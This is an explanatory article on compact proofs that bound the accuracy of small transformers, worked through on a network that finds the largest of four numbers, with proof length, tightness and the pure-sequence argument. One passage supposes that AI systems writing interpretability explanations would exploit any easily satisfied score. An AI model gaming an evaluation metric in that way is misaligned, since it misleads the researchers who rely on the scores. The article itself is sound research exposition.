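# Compact Proofs of Neural Network Performance from Mechanistic Interpretability

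## What compact proofs are for and what a reader needs to know first

A compact proof is a checkable argument that a particular trained neural network achieves at least a stated level of performance over a whole set of inputs. This guaranteed level is called the bound, and it is usually a lower bound on accuracy, such as "at least 95% of inputs get the right answer". A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs on example data are good. Checking the proof takes less computation than running the network on every input because the proof uses something we know about how the weights produce the answer. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach on networks small enough for a person to understand almost completely.

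People usually judge a neural network by testing it on a sample of inputs. This gives a good estimate of its average behaviour but poor evidence about rare behaviour. If a network fails on one input in a million, a test of 10,000 random inputs will miss the failure about 99 times in 100, but a service that handles a billion requests will encounter it about a thousand times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes this pattern in language models: a model can look safe in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it processes billions of requests. Training does little to rule out such failures because it minimises the average error, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out. Deliberate attacks can also make the rare inputs common.

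The obvious alternative is a brute-force proof, which runs the network on every possible input and counts the right answers. This works for very small problems. One of the networks in the 2024 paper receives four numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. In a February 2024 talk, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross counts 16,777,216 possible sequences (64 to the fourth power). Gross told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that running them all takes about a minute. But each further number in the input multiplies the work by 64. Gross guessed that twenty numbers would take something like the training time of GPT-4. Even that looks too low, because sixteen extra numbers multiply the one minute by 64 to the sixteenth power, about 8 × 10^28.

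A compact proof is a middle option between testing a sample of inputs and running the network on all of them. If the network handles many inputs by the same mechanism, one can group those inputs and work out the worst result any of them could produce. The conclusion then covers every input without a separate run for each.

Filan questioned this motivation because someone worried about rare disasters cares little about overall accuracy. A bound of 95% still allows failures on 5% of inputs, which could include all the disastrous ones. Gross answered that the proofs already split the inputs into cases and bound the worst result in each, so the same strategy could give some cases more weight or prove a limit on the number of failures. He conceded that the bounds might get much worse. The 2024 proofs all bound accuracy over uniformly random inputs, so they don't show how much worse the bounds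 would get.

### A small network to keep in mind

The network that finds the largest of four numbers is a very small version of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. It is simple enough to show all the parts that matter later. An example input is the sequence 40, 62, 3, 0, which Gross used in the February talk.

Each of the 64 possible numbers is a token, a symbol from a fixed vocabulary. (In a language model, the tokens are words and pieces of words.) The input format doesn't mark 62 as larger than 40, so training has to build the ordering into the weights. The network first looks up each token's embedding, a list of 32 numbers, and adds a second list that depends on the token's position in the sequence. The result is the initial value of a running sum, one per position, to which each later layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*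 (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

An attention layer then moves information between positions. At the last position, where this network gives its answer, the layer computes a score for each of the four tokens. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The layer also derives a vector from each token, mixes the four vectors in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the residual stream. In the networks that Gross and colleagues trained, the score rises by about 1.24 on average when the token increases by 1. Since *e* to the power 1.24 is about 3.4, a token gets roughly 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1. In the sequence 40, 62, 3, 0, practically all the attention goes to 62. If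 the 40 were replaced by 61, the 62 would still get a little over three quarters.

The last step multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives 64 numbers called logits, one for each possible answer. The network predicts the token with the highest logit. In Gross's example, 62 has a logit of 32.6, while its neighbours 61 and 63 have 16.8 and 0.6, so the network gets the right answer by a wide margin. A language model also computes logits this way, but it then applies softmax to them and draws the next token from the resulting probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains.

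Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too, and one can study the terms separately. Elhage and colleagues worked this out for one-layer models that have attention and nothing else. Leaving positions aside, the whole of the running example fits on one line:

logits = softmax( q E Q Kᵀ Eᵀ Xᵀ / √d ) · X E V O U + q E U

Here X records which tokens are in the sequence, q is the last token, E is the embedding matrix, U is the unembedding matrix, and d is 32, the length of the vectors. Q, K, V and O are the attention layer's four weight matrices. In this field, a "circuit" is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable piece of the computation. The QK circuit, E Q Kᵀ Eᵀ, is a 64 × 64 table of how strongly each possible last token attends to each token. The OV circuit, E V O U, is a 64 × 64 table of how attending to each token affects each logit. The remaining term,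 E U, is the direct path, which bypasses attention.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer such parts into an algorithm that a person can follow. Elhage and colleagues compare it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The algorithm in the running example is short. The model attends more to larger tokens, then copies whatever it attends to.

To check the part about attention against the weights, one needs a way to see whether a table of 4,096 numbers has a simple pattern in it. Singular value decomposition (SVD) does this. It writes any matrix M as a sum of pieces,

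M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each piece is one column of numbers (u) times one row (v), scaled by a singular value σ, and the largest piece comes first. A matrix that needs only one piece has rank one. Keeping the first few pieces and dropping the others gives a low-rank approximation, which is much cheaper to handle: a rank-one version of the 64 × 64 table takes a column of 64, a row of 64 and a scale.

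In the QK circuit of the running example, the first singular value is around 7,800 and the second is around 13. In the first piece, the column, which corresponds to the last token, is almost constant, with every entry close to 1/8. The row, which corresponds to the token being attended to, rises steadily with that token's size. So whatever the last token is, attention grows with size, which matches the English explanation. The pieces that the approximation drops are small but not zero, so a proof has to account for them, and doing so is most of the difficulty.

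The running example has no multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which nearly all larger transformers alternate with attention. An MLP multiplies by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a matrix again. A common choice for this function is ReLU, or max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each ReLU has two cases, so a hundred of them have up to 2^100 combinations, and the computation needed for proofs about networks grows quickly. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis, partly because they had made much less progress in understanding them. Gross told Filan that nonlinearities seem to be the hardest parts of a network to compress.

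### How earlier verification worked, and what changes

Researchers had been proving things about neural networks for years before 2024, mostly with case analysis and interval propagation. *Reluplex* (2017), an early example of case analysis, splits a problem at a ReLU into one sub-problem where the unit is active and another where it outputs zero, and keeps splitting if necessary until only linear problems remain. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) places this method in a wider family that also computes bounds to discard whole branches early. Interval propagation starts from a range of values for each input and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain every later value. Current tools combine refined forms of both methods. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition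 (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). These tools typically check local robustness, which means that the network's classification stays the same for every input within a small distance of one reference input, such as a photograph. In the competition's vision-transformer benchmark, each pixel value may change by up to 1/255 of its range, and the networks have two or three layers.

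A certificate of this kind establishes how the network behaves only within one small neighbourhood of inputs. Even many certificates together do not give a figure for accuracy unless their neighbourhoods cover the whole input space. A compact proof makes a claim about one fixed set of weights and all the inputs together. In the running example, that claim is a single number that holds for all 16.8 million sequences.

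Verification researchers also use the word "global", but in a different sense. "Global robustness" means that any two inputs that are close together must get similar outputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) classes this as a relational property because it compares two runs of the network. Global robustness is much harder to verify than local robustness. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that existing global tools can handle tens of neurons, while local tools can handle thousands. Global robustness does not guarantee accuracy over all inputs, since a network that gives every input the same answer is perfectly robust but could be wrong most of the time.

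The other change is that Gross and colleagues base their proof strategies on the particular algorithm they found in the weights. Earlier strategies, they observe, tend to draw only on the architecture, which many networks share. The new proofs still use case analysis, which Gross regards as the first step in any of them, but the mechanism now determines the cases. PAC-Bayes bounds, a family of results from statistics, also concern performance over a whole distribution. They tend to give statistical guarantees about whatever a known training procedure produces, whereas a compact proof concerns the specific network that training produced.

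### Origins, and a change of aim

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, funded the project. Its founder, Paul Christiano, gave the initial support and advised the team, "loosely" according to Jason Gross's February 2024 slides. ARC has its own programme on heuristic arguments, which estimate a network's behaviour without guaranteeing it. Gross came from software verification, where he had worked on verified encryption code for the web's HTTPS protocol and on the proof assistant Coq, but the slides say he took up interpretability because he admired Neel Nanda's write-up of a network that had learned modular addition. Gross and seven co-authors, among them Rajashree Agrawal and Lawrence Chan, released the paper in June 2024 and published it in the main track of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that year. Later papers covered modular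 addition and then multiplication in finite groups.

Gross told Filan that the work started as an attempt to get proofs about networks and "sort of morphed" into using proofs as a benchmark for interpretability. Proofs about networks are very hard to get, he said, but trying to write one already teaches interpretability researchers something, such as which parts of a network they understand least.

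The documents fit this account, though they show the change happening early. The February 2024 talk, four months before the paper, already had "Formal Proof Size as a Metric" in its subtitle, while the paper's abstract still leads with formal guarantees. By October, Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), another talk by the team, offered a way of "Measuring Quality of Understanding", and the NeurIPS slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) summarize the whole project as using proof length as a metric.

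Interpretability needs a way to grade explanations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as still largely qualitative, dependent on human judgement and without a shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Researchers do have quantitative tests of faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. Most of these tests replace some of the network's internal values and check whether its behaviour stays the same. Gross objected in the February talk that "I ran the model on every input" passes all such tests perfectly and explains nothing. The problem is its length, which a score rewarding both short proofs and tight bounds would penalise. Gross expects this to matter most when AI systems write the explanations, since a system under strong pressure to score well will exploit any measure it can satisfy easily.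 *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging interpretability work, treats compact proofs as a method for grading the accuracy and simplicity of explanations that came from elsewhere.

Both aims rest on the claim that nobody can write a reasonably short proof with a reasonably good bound without understanding the network. If that is right, a guarantee is also evidence of understanding. In practice, a proof can still fail as a guarantee but help measure understanding, because a guarantee is useful only if the bound is high, while a measurement needs only numbers that can be compared. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which Gross co-wrote, outlines a procedure for turning an automatically learned description of a language model into a proof, so that each proof need not be written by hand. For a full model, the resulting bound is vacuous, meaning that it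 is so weak it rules nothing out. The paper still uses one of the error terms in the failed proof to measure what the description leaves unexplained.

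## Stating the theorem and counting the length of its proof

Every theorem in this work has the same form. It states that a network's average score over some distribution of inputs is at least b:

E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b

Here M is the network, t is an input and l is the right answer for t. The function f scores the network's output against the right answer, and E averages this score over inputs and answers drawn from a distribution D. In the running example, t is a sequence of four numbers, l is the largest of them, and D makes all 16,777,216 sequences equally likely. Gross and colleagues set f to 1 if the highest logit belongs to the right answer and 0 otherwise, so the average score is the accuracy.

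The proofs analyze this score using differences between logits. For each wrong answer i, let Δᵢ be the logit of i minus the logit of the right answer. The network is right exactly when every Δᵢ is negative. For the sequence 40, 62, 3, 0, the difference for the wrong answer 61 is 16.8 − 32.6 = −15.8. If a proof can show that every Δᵢ is below some negative limit, the network must be right, so the proof doesn't need the exact values.

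The template is very general because f can be any exactly defined score, but that requirement excludes properties such as harmlessness, which nobody can define exactly.

### A program and an argument

Each proof has two parts. One is a program, C, that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, Q, that this number is never too high, whatever weights C receives:

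for every set of weights M′, C(M′) ≤ E[ f(l, M′(t)) ]

If Q is correct, running C on the trained network M gives a valid bound, b = C(M). The whole proof consists of Q and a trace of that run, which records every step of the computation.

In the brute-force proof, C is a short loop:

```
correct = 0
for each possible sequence t:
    if M's highest logit on t is at max(t):
        correct = correct + 1
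return correct / number of sequences
```

Q is trivial here because the program returns the accuracy by definition, so its output can't exceed the accuracy. The October 2024 slides from Topos Institute leave this step as an exercise. The substance of the proof is all in the trace, which gives an accuracy of 99.73% for the network on those slides.

In a compact proof, C does less and Q does more. C divides the inputs into cases and finds, for each case, a score bᵢ that no input in the case falls below. It then weights each of these scores by the probability pᵢ of its case:

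E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + …

For accuracy, bᵢ is 1 if C can establish that the network gets every input in the case right, and 0 if it can't. Q has to show that the cases cover all the inputs, and that the few quantities C computes for a case are enough to justify bᵢ for every input in it. In the code on the Topos Institute slides, comments at the top of two functions list what each function may assume and what it must return. One must return lower and upper bounds on the attention that the largest token receives, over every order in which the earlier tokens could appear. Q has to show that the functions meet these requirements.

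Requiring C to be valid for every set of weights, even when only one network is of interest, keeps everything particular to that network out of Q. Gross and colleagues could therefore write each argument once and run the program on 151 networks they had trained from different random starting points.

### What happens if the explanation is false

In the 2024 proofs, most of what the researchers know about the network goes into the design of C. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, made the explanation a separate input instead. Their networks learn to multiply the elements of a finite group, a mathematical structure with one operation. A program called the verifier, V, receives the network's weights θ, the group G and a string of text π that encodes an explanation of the network. It must satisfy

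V(θ, G, π) ≤ α(θ) for every string π

where α(θ) is the true accuracy. This requirement is called soundness. It covers false strings and gibberish as well as correct explanations, so the verifier can't take anything in π on trust.

Suppose π is the string "the accuracy is 99.9%", and V returns whatever number π contains. The result is correct for a network that really is 99.9% accurate. But anyone could pair the same string with an untrained network, and V would again return 99.9%, which is far too high. V is therefore unsound, and its output proves nothing even about the accurate network. V could check the number by running the network on every input, but it wouldn't need π to do that.

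The strings that Wu and colleagues use label each neuron with the piece of mathematics that it supposedly implements. The verifier V uses these labels to build an idealized model that follows the explanation exactly. It computes the margin by which the right answer's logit exceeds the others in that model, then limits how far the real network's logits can be from the idealized ones. V counts an input as correct only if the margin is larger than the possible error. If the labels are wrong, the idealized model is a poor match, so the possible error is large and the accuracy bound drops, perhaps to zero, but the bound can't exceed the network's true accuracy.

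Some proofs about the largest-number network use a whole number g, and C treats another token as safely small only if it is at least g below the maximum. Every choice of g gives a valid bound, so C doesn't need any information about how g was chosen. A good choice does give a much higher bound.

### Measuring length and tightness

Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the length of the trace and ignore Q, reasoning that the weights alone take up more space than any reasonable Q. This slightly overstates the case for the running example, since the network has only 8,320 weights and some of the arguments go on for pages. But the traces are much longer than either the weights or Q. The brute-force run takes about 2^47 floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers, and even the shortest proofs in the paper take around two million.

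Proof length has little to do with the size of the program. The brute-force loop takes only a few lines but gives the longest proof in the paper. Gross told Filan that a compact proof compresses the work of running the network on every input, which is different from finding the shortest description of the network. A sparse model could have more parameters than the original and still allow a shorter proof, if running each input involved only a few of them.

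The paper measures a proof's length in two ways. The first is how the running time grows with the size of the problem. If v is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, k the length of the sequence and d the length of the network's vectors, the running time of brute force grows as v^(k+1)·k·d, because there are v^k sequences and each takes on the order of v·k·d operations. This measure gives an idea of how the proof would scale to a larger network, but it leaves out constant factors. The second measure is an estimate of the FLOPs at one particular size. The team ran their code on phantom arrays, which have a shape but no contents, and added up the operations that each step would need. Wu and colleagues instead measured how long their verifier took to run.

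Both measures leave out the work of finding the proof. Gross told Filan that a compact proof is one that is quick to check, however long someone spent studying the network beforehand or finding a complicated string that the proof includes. For singular value decomposition, for example, the team counts only the work of checking a proposed answer, which means confirming that the columns and rows form two sets of perpendicular vectors of length 1 and that multiplying everything out gives the original matrix. Similarly, the slides from Topos Institute describe the search for the gap g as slow, but the proof only has to use the g that the search found.

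Leaving the search for a proof out of its length is the normal convention in mathematics, and it suits the use of proofs to measure understanding. But the search still takes time, which matters to someone who only wants a guarantee about one network. In the running example, brute force takes about a minute, so analyzing the network could not have saved time overall. Leaving out the search makes practical sense when one argument applies to many networks or when brute force is infeasible.

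The length of a proof also depends on the formal system it is written in. Gross and colleagues allow any system where the time to check a proof is proportional to its length, such as standard set theory or the logic behind the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that mechanically checks every step of a proof. They exclude dependently typed systems, such as Coq and Lean, unless one measures checking time instead of length. The checker in these systems can run programs, so "C(M) = 0.9973, by computation" could be a complete one-line proof, even though checking it would involve running the network 16.8 million times.

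The other quantity to measure is tightness, the bound divided by the true accuracy. The 151 networks are right on 99.92% of sequences on average. A proof that guarantees 90% for a network with that accuracy has a tightness of about 0.90. Brute force always has a tightness of 1. A program that returns 0 without reading the weights is also sound and takes almost no computation, but its tightness is 0.

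Between these extremes, one has to trade length against tightness. In the February 2024 slides, Gross states the goal in two ways: find the shortest proof of a given bound, or find the best bound for a given proof length. In practice, Gross started with the length. Gross told Filan that one might decide that the proof's length may grow no faster than the cube of the vocabulary size, and then see how much of the network's behaviour can be explained within that limit.

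### The straight line that understanding has to beat

A proof can be made shorter without any understanding of the network. If a network is always right, running it on half the inputs and assuming it fails on the rest proves an accuracy of at least 50% with half the computation of brute force. Running it on a tenth of the inputs would prove at least 10%. On a graph of bound against computation, these proofs form a straight line from the program that returns 0 to the brute-force proof.

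Filan suggested that this only works if the network is perfectly accurate. Gross replied that one can run the network on only the inputs it gets right, so the line keeps the same slope until it reaches the true accuracy and then goes flat. Choosing those inputs requires knowing the answers in advance, but that is part of the search for the proof and doesn't count toward the proof's length.

Gross and colleagues hypothesized that understanding a network would produce proofs above this line. In the running example, the line is easy to beat. Brute force uses 2^47 FLOPs on 2^24 sequences, or 2^23 on each, so 2^25 FLOPs covers only four sequences and proves an accuracy of at least 0.00002%. Any proof of that length with a meaningful bound is millions of times above the line, but only because the line is so close to zero there.

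This makes comparing proofs with each other more informative. Gross told Filan that the ideal comparison would be with the best bound that any proof of the same length could reach. Nobody has worked out that bound, but it must also be low for the shortest proofs. Gross thinks the best one can do is run a single input if there is only enough time to run the network about once.

### Other distributions, scores and kinds of claim

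An appendix by Gross and colleagues explains how to adapt the proofs to other kinds of claim. The distribution is the easiest thing to change. One part of C bounds the score in each case and a much simpler part combines the results, so a new distribution only requires new values for the probabilities pᵢ. The bound stays valid but may become much weaker, because the researchers chose the cases with the uniform distribution in mind.

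For example, the networks copy tokens reliably only from about 7 upwards. This hardly matters under the uniform distribution, because only 2,401 sequences, or 0.014% of the total, consist entirely of numbers below 7. If a user mostly entered small numbers, those sequences would dominate the average, and both the bound and the true accuracy could be far lower.

The same division into cases gives worst-case claims. Because bᵢ holds for every input in its case, an adversary who picks the inputs can't push the average score below the smallest bᵢ. For accuracy, each bᵢ is either 0 or 1, so one failed case reduces this guarantee to 0. A limit on the number of failures is easier to get. A bound of 95% means that at most about 839,000 of the 16.8 million sequences fail, whereas a network with the average accuracy of 99.92% fails on about 13,400. Such a network handles the other 825,000 or so correctly,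 but the proof doesn't identify which ones they are.

One can also replace accuracy with log-loss, the quantity that training usually minimises. It depends on the same differences between logits:

log-loss = log(1 + the sum of e^Δᵢ over all wrong answers i)

In the example with 62 as the maximum, the wrong answer 61 adds e^−15.8, or about 0.00000014, to the sum. To bound the loss, C would put its upper limits for the Δᵢ into this formula instead of only checking that they are negative. According to Gross and colleagues, that is enough for brute force and for the simplest compact proof. Their shorter proofs need more work because they skip sequences where the second-largest number is too close to the largest. When the proof bounds accuracy, each skipped sequence adds at most one wrong answer. Log-loss has no maximum, so the proof would need a separate limit for each of these sequences.

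Upper bounds on performance, which limit how well a network can do, should need little new mathematics. Most of the theorems already bound the relevant quantities from both sides, and in most of the others one can swap minimum and maximum. Brute force can sometimes work even when the set of inputs is infinite. If the input space is compact, which roughly means that finitely many regions can cover it however small the regions are, and the probability density is computable, a program can calculate the average to any desired accuracy.

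### How formal the published proofs are

Gross told Filan in March 2025 that C is a function in PyTorch, a standard Python library for neural networks, and that Q is a pen-and-paper argument, "although it could be done in a proof assistant". The 2024 paper prints only the arguments and leaves the traces of C implicit, so readers who want a trace have to run the code.

There is also a gap between the numbers in Q and the numbers in the computer. Q reasons about real numbers, which have unlimited precision, while the network and C use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which round after every operation. To close the gap, one would need to prove two further limits. The first, ε, covers the difference between the bound that C would compute with real numbers and the one it actually computes. The second, ε′, covers the difference between the accuracy of the real-number network and that of the network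 as it runs. The final guarantee would then be

accuracy of the network as it runs ≥ b − ε − ε′

Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can supply these limits, but they leave this for later. Wu and colleagues also set rounding errors aside. The errors are probably harmless in most cases, because rounding can change an answer only when two logits are almost equal, and in the example above they differ by almost 16. But without values for ε and ε′, the published bounds are strictly theorems about an idealized network with exact arithmetic. Brute force largely avoids this problem because it runs the actual network.

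No machine-checked version of the published proofs seems to have appeared. The NeurIPS slides by Gross and colleagues list automatic formalization as an open problem and mention AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, as a possible tool. A funding proposal, Manifund's *formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp*, combines Lean with interpretability, but it concerns a theoretical question about attention heads rather than the bounds for these networks.

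Part of the difficulty is that current proof assistants are slow on large problems. Checking time often grows faster than the size of the program. Gross told Filan that checking one proof from Gross's doctoral work on software would have taken over 4 million years. Gross blames the tools more than the mathematics, and estimates that at most two performance engineers have worked on Coq in its roughly 40 years.

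The code on the Topos Institute slides has an error that a machine check would catch. Its version of C counts 2,080 sequences as correct without checking their logits, namely those in which every token, except possibly the last, is the maximum. A network that got every sequence wrong would therefore still receive a bound of about 0.012%, so this version of C isn't sound. The effect on any bound is tiny, and the algorithm in the paper doesn't necessarily have the same flaw. But Q has to hold for every possible set of weights, and a proof assistant would have rejected it for this program.

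## A first working proof: a transformer that finds the largest number

The running example comes from a family of tasks that Gross and colleagues call Max-of-K, in which a model reads K numbers and outputs the largest. They wanted the simplest setting for asking whether one can reason about a network using less computation than running it on every possible input. They set K to 4 because that was the longest input for which the brute-force proof was computationally feasible. Each of their 151 networks has one attention layer with one attention head (one set of query, key, value and output matrices).

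Training one network took less than an hour on an ordinary processor and used 384,000 random sequences, under 2.5% of the possible inputs. The networks still reach an average accuracy of 0.9992 over all possible inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.0015 between networks. Most of those inputs were not in the training data, so the networks can't be relying on memorized sequences and must handle many inputs in the same way.

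### Splitting the network into five tables

The formula for the logits given earlier left positions aside, but attention could depend on where a number stands as well as on its size. To separate the two effects, Gross and colleagues fold the average position vector into the token embeddings and treat only the deviations from it as positional. The logit of any answer i is then

logit(i) = direct(q, i) + Σⱼ wⱼ · [ OV(tⱼ, i) + OVpos(j, i) ]

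where q is the last token and tⱼ is the token at position j. The attention weights wⱼ are the softmax of the scores QK(q, tⱼ) + QKpos(q, j). Everything the network does with a sequence comes from these five tables of numbers:

| Table | Size | What an entry gives | Average in the 151 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK | 64 × 64 | the score that the last token gives to token t | rises by 1.236 when t increases by 1 |
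| QKpos | 64 × 4 | the extra score for position j | 0.31 in size |
| OV | 64 × 64 | what attending to token t adds to logit i | 21.68 higher for i = t than for other answers |
| OVpos | 4 × 64 | what attending to position j adds to logit i | negligible |
| direct | 64 × 64 | what the last token adds to logit i by itself | 2.54 in size |

The QK and OV tables carry out the algorithm described earlier, attending more to larger tokens and then copying them. The other tables contribute little. Setting every entry of QKpos to zero changed the average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so information about the order of the numbers does not help the networks. The direct path slightly favours large answers, which makes sense because large numbers are more often the maximum. It also slightly favours the last token.

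### Near-ties are the hard cases

These averages are enough to predict which sequences will cause trouble. Suppose that the largest number is t and the other three numbers are all t − 1. Each step up in size multiplies attention by 3.442, so the largest number gets

3.442 / (3.442 + 3) ≈ 0.53

of the attention and the three copies of t − 1 share the other 0.47. Attending to t favours the answer t over t − 1 by about 21.7, and attending to t − 1 favours t − 1 by about the same amount. The two effects nearly cancel, and the right logit wins by only (0.534 − 0.466) × 21.7, or about 1.5.

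This calculation ignores the direct path, whose entries average 2.54 in size and could easily reverse a lead of 1.5, especially if the last token is one of the copies of t − 1. This risk falls quickly as the other numbers get further below t. By the same calculation, the lead is about 13 if the other three numbers are all t − 2, and about 19 if they are all t − 3.

The team also looked at less favourable figures than the averages for one network they studied closely. When that network attends to the maximum, the right answer usually leads its nearest rival by at least 7. Attending to a smaller token can favour some wrong answer by about 43, but smaller tokens get less attention. Scaled by the attention a token gets relative to the maximum, the 43 shrinks to about 13 for a token just below the maximum, 1.1 for a token three below and 0.3 for a token four below. So in practice only the numbers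 immediately below the maximum could cause a wrong answer.

The extreme case with three copies of t − 1 occurs in only 252 of the 16.8 million sequences. Milder near-ties are common. About 6% of all sequences contain both the maximum and the number just below it. The network still gets most of these right, since a single copy of t − 1 among much smaller numbers leaves the right answer about 12 ahead. They are harder to handle in the proof, for reasons explained below.

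### Worst cases in place of averages

Setting QKpos to zero was an ablation, a test of faithfulness that replaces some of a network's internal values. It gives good evidence about typical inputs, but another replacement value might have harmed the network's performance more.

Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as *pessimal ablations*, an approach that Rajashree Agrawal developed for the project. A pessimal ablation sets the unexplained parts of the network to whatever values hurt performance most. If the network still gets an input right, those parts can't change the answer, whatever their actual values are.

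Pessimal ablation saves no work by itself, because one would still have to find the worst values for each of the 16.8 million sequences. The proofs therefore also need a *relaxation*, a smaller and easier set of cases that don't have to be possible inputs. For every real input, the set must include a case on which the score is no better, and checking a few extreme cases must be enough to settle the rest. Optimization software usually searches for extreme cases while it runs. Gross and colleagues instead proved by hand, in Q, which cases can be extreme, so C only has to evaluate those cases with the network's weights.

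The most obvious relaxation is to assume that all the attention goes to the most harmful token, but this gives a bound of practically 0%. The bound is valid because the attention weights are positive and add up to 1, and a weighted average can't be larger than the largest value in it, so the assumption covers every possible pattern of attention. For the sequence 40, 62, 3, 0, all the attention might go to 40, and the network would then answer 40. The same thing happens for any sequence with two different numbers, so only the 64 sequences that repeat a single number could pass.

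This relaxation includes situations that never arise. No real sequence puts the network's attention on a 40 instead of a 62, because the softmax gives far more attention to the 62. A useful relaxation has to preserve the connection between the tokens in a sequence and the attention they receive.

### Pure sequences

The cubic proof, whose cost grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, does preserve it. Choose a maximum m, a last token q and a wrong answer i. The proof uses four quantities:

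- a(t) is the score that q gives to token t
- b(j) is the extra score for position j
- v(t) is the amount by which attending to t favours the wrong answer i over the right answer m
- r is the direct path's preference for i over m, plus the most that OVpos could add to it

The difference between the wrong logit and the right one then satisfies

Δᵢ ≤ r + [ Σⱼ v(tⱼ) · e^(a(tⱼ) + b(j)) ] / [ Σⱼ e^(a(tⱼ) + b(j)) ]

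The fraction is the attention-weighted average of v over the sequence, with the softmax written out. The network is right if the whole expression is negative for every wrong answer i. The denominator is always positive, so multiplying by it leaves the sign alone. The right-hand side is therefore negative exactly when

Σⱼ e^b(j) · h(tⱼ) < 0, where h(t) = e^a(t) · (v(t) + r)

This is a plain sum with one term for each position. h(t) measures the harm a token does by combining how much attention the token receives with how strongly it pushes the network toward a wrong answer, so a token with a strong push does little harm if it receives almost no attention.

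In the near-tie from before, the maximum is 62. If we let i be 61, ignore r and the positions, and scale the attention so that e^a(62) is 1, then the 62 contributes −21.7 to the sum and each 61 contributes 21.7 / 3.442, or 6.3. A 40 would contribute practically nothing. Three copies of 61 contribute 18.9, so the total is −2.8 and the network is still right.

A sequence may contain several different tokens besides the maximum and the last token. If we replace all of these other tokens with copies of the one with the largest h, no replacement can decrease the sum. So if the sum is negative after the replacements, it was negative before them, and the network gets the original sequence right.

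The new sequence contains at most three distinct tokens: the maximum, the last token and one other. Gross and colleagues call this a *pure sequence*. For 40, 62, 3, 0, the relevant pure sequences are 40, 62, 40, 0 and 3, 62, 3, 0. If the check succeeds for both, the network must also be right on the original sequence. Topos Institute's slides state the rule that if the model succeeds when all the other tokens are A, it also succeeds when they are better than A. C doesn't need to identify the worst token in advance, because it goes through every possible third token.

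The published argument reaches the same conclusion but is longer. If a sequence contains two different tokens x and y, changing the y into an x and changing the x into a y move the score in opposite directions (or leave it unchanged). A mixed sequence therefore scores between two purer ones, so the extreme scores must come from pure sequences. The authors call this property convexity. It follows from the form of softmax and the single attention layer, so it holds whatever the weights are, and they expect it to apply to other tasks where a network retrieves one element of its input.

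The proof uses little of the explanation. Gross told Filan that this step requires only the insight that the network gets the right answer by paying attention to a single token, with everything else treated as an error term. That token happens to be the maximum. C reads the exact scores from the QK table, without relying on them rising with token size or on the table being close to rank one. If a network attended to the wrong tokens, the same C would return a valid but low bound.

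### Order, positions and wrong answers

The copies of the third token t′ can be in different positions, and QKpos gives some positions slightly more attention than others. In a pure sequence, every position before the last contains either the maximum m or t′. The total of e^b(j) over these positions is fixed, so moving the copies of t′ only changes how that total is split between t′ and m. The sum above is linear in t′'s share, so it is largest when t′ has either the positions that attract the most attention or those that attract the least.

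C therefore tries only these two arrangements. This saves little with four numbers, because there are never more than three arrangements to try, but it saves much more with twenty, where nine copies of t′ could occupy the first nineteen positions in 92,378 ways.

For OVpos, the proof uses the crude method that failed for the tokens and assumes all the attention goes to the most harmful position. No real sequence combines this with the token attention that C uses elsewhere in the same calculation. The assumption weakens the bound only slightly because the entries of OVpos are small. Gross and colleagues say they could have proved a finer version but did not.

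C uses another pessimistic approximation to save time. It finds the worst wrong answer separately for the direct path and for each token that receives attention. The worst wrong answer might be 63 for the direct path and 61 for the attended token, but C adds the two amounts as if they both supported the same wrong answer. Checking all 64 answers for every pure sequence would be more accurate, but the amount of computation would then grow with the fourth power of the vocabulary size.

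### Counting the sequences that pass

C works through every combination of a maximum m, a last token q and a number c, which says how many of the earlier positions hold something smaller than m. For each combination, it lists the third tokens t′ for which the worst case still gives the right answer. If the list has n tokens on it, the network is also right on every mixture of them, so C adds

(K − 1 choose c) · nᶜ

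sequences to its count. The first factor is the number of ways to choose which of the earlier positions hold the smaller numbers. At the end, C divides the count by the total number of sequences.

The bound loses accuracy at this step. For example, 63³ = 250,047 sequences end in 63 after three smaller numbers, and C counts them all as correct if each of the 63 possible third tokens passes. If 62 fails, because the lead of about 1.5 in the sequence 62, 62, 62, 63 is too small to absorb all the pessimistic choices above, C counts only 62³ = 238,328. That one bad case makes C discard all 11,719 sequences that contain a 62. Most of them are easy for the network. In 62, 3, 3, 63, for instance, the right answer leads by about 12.

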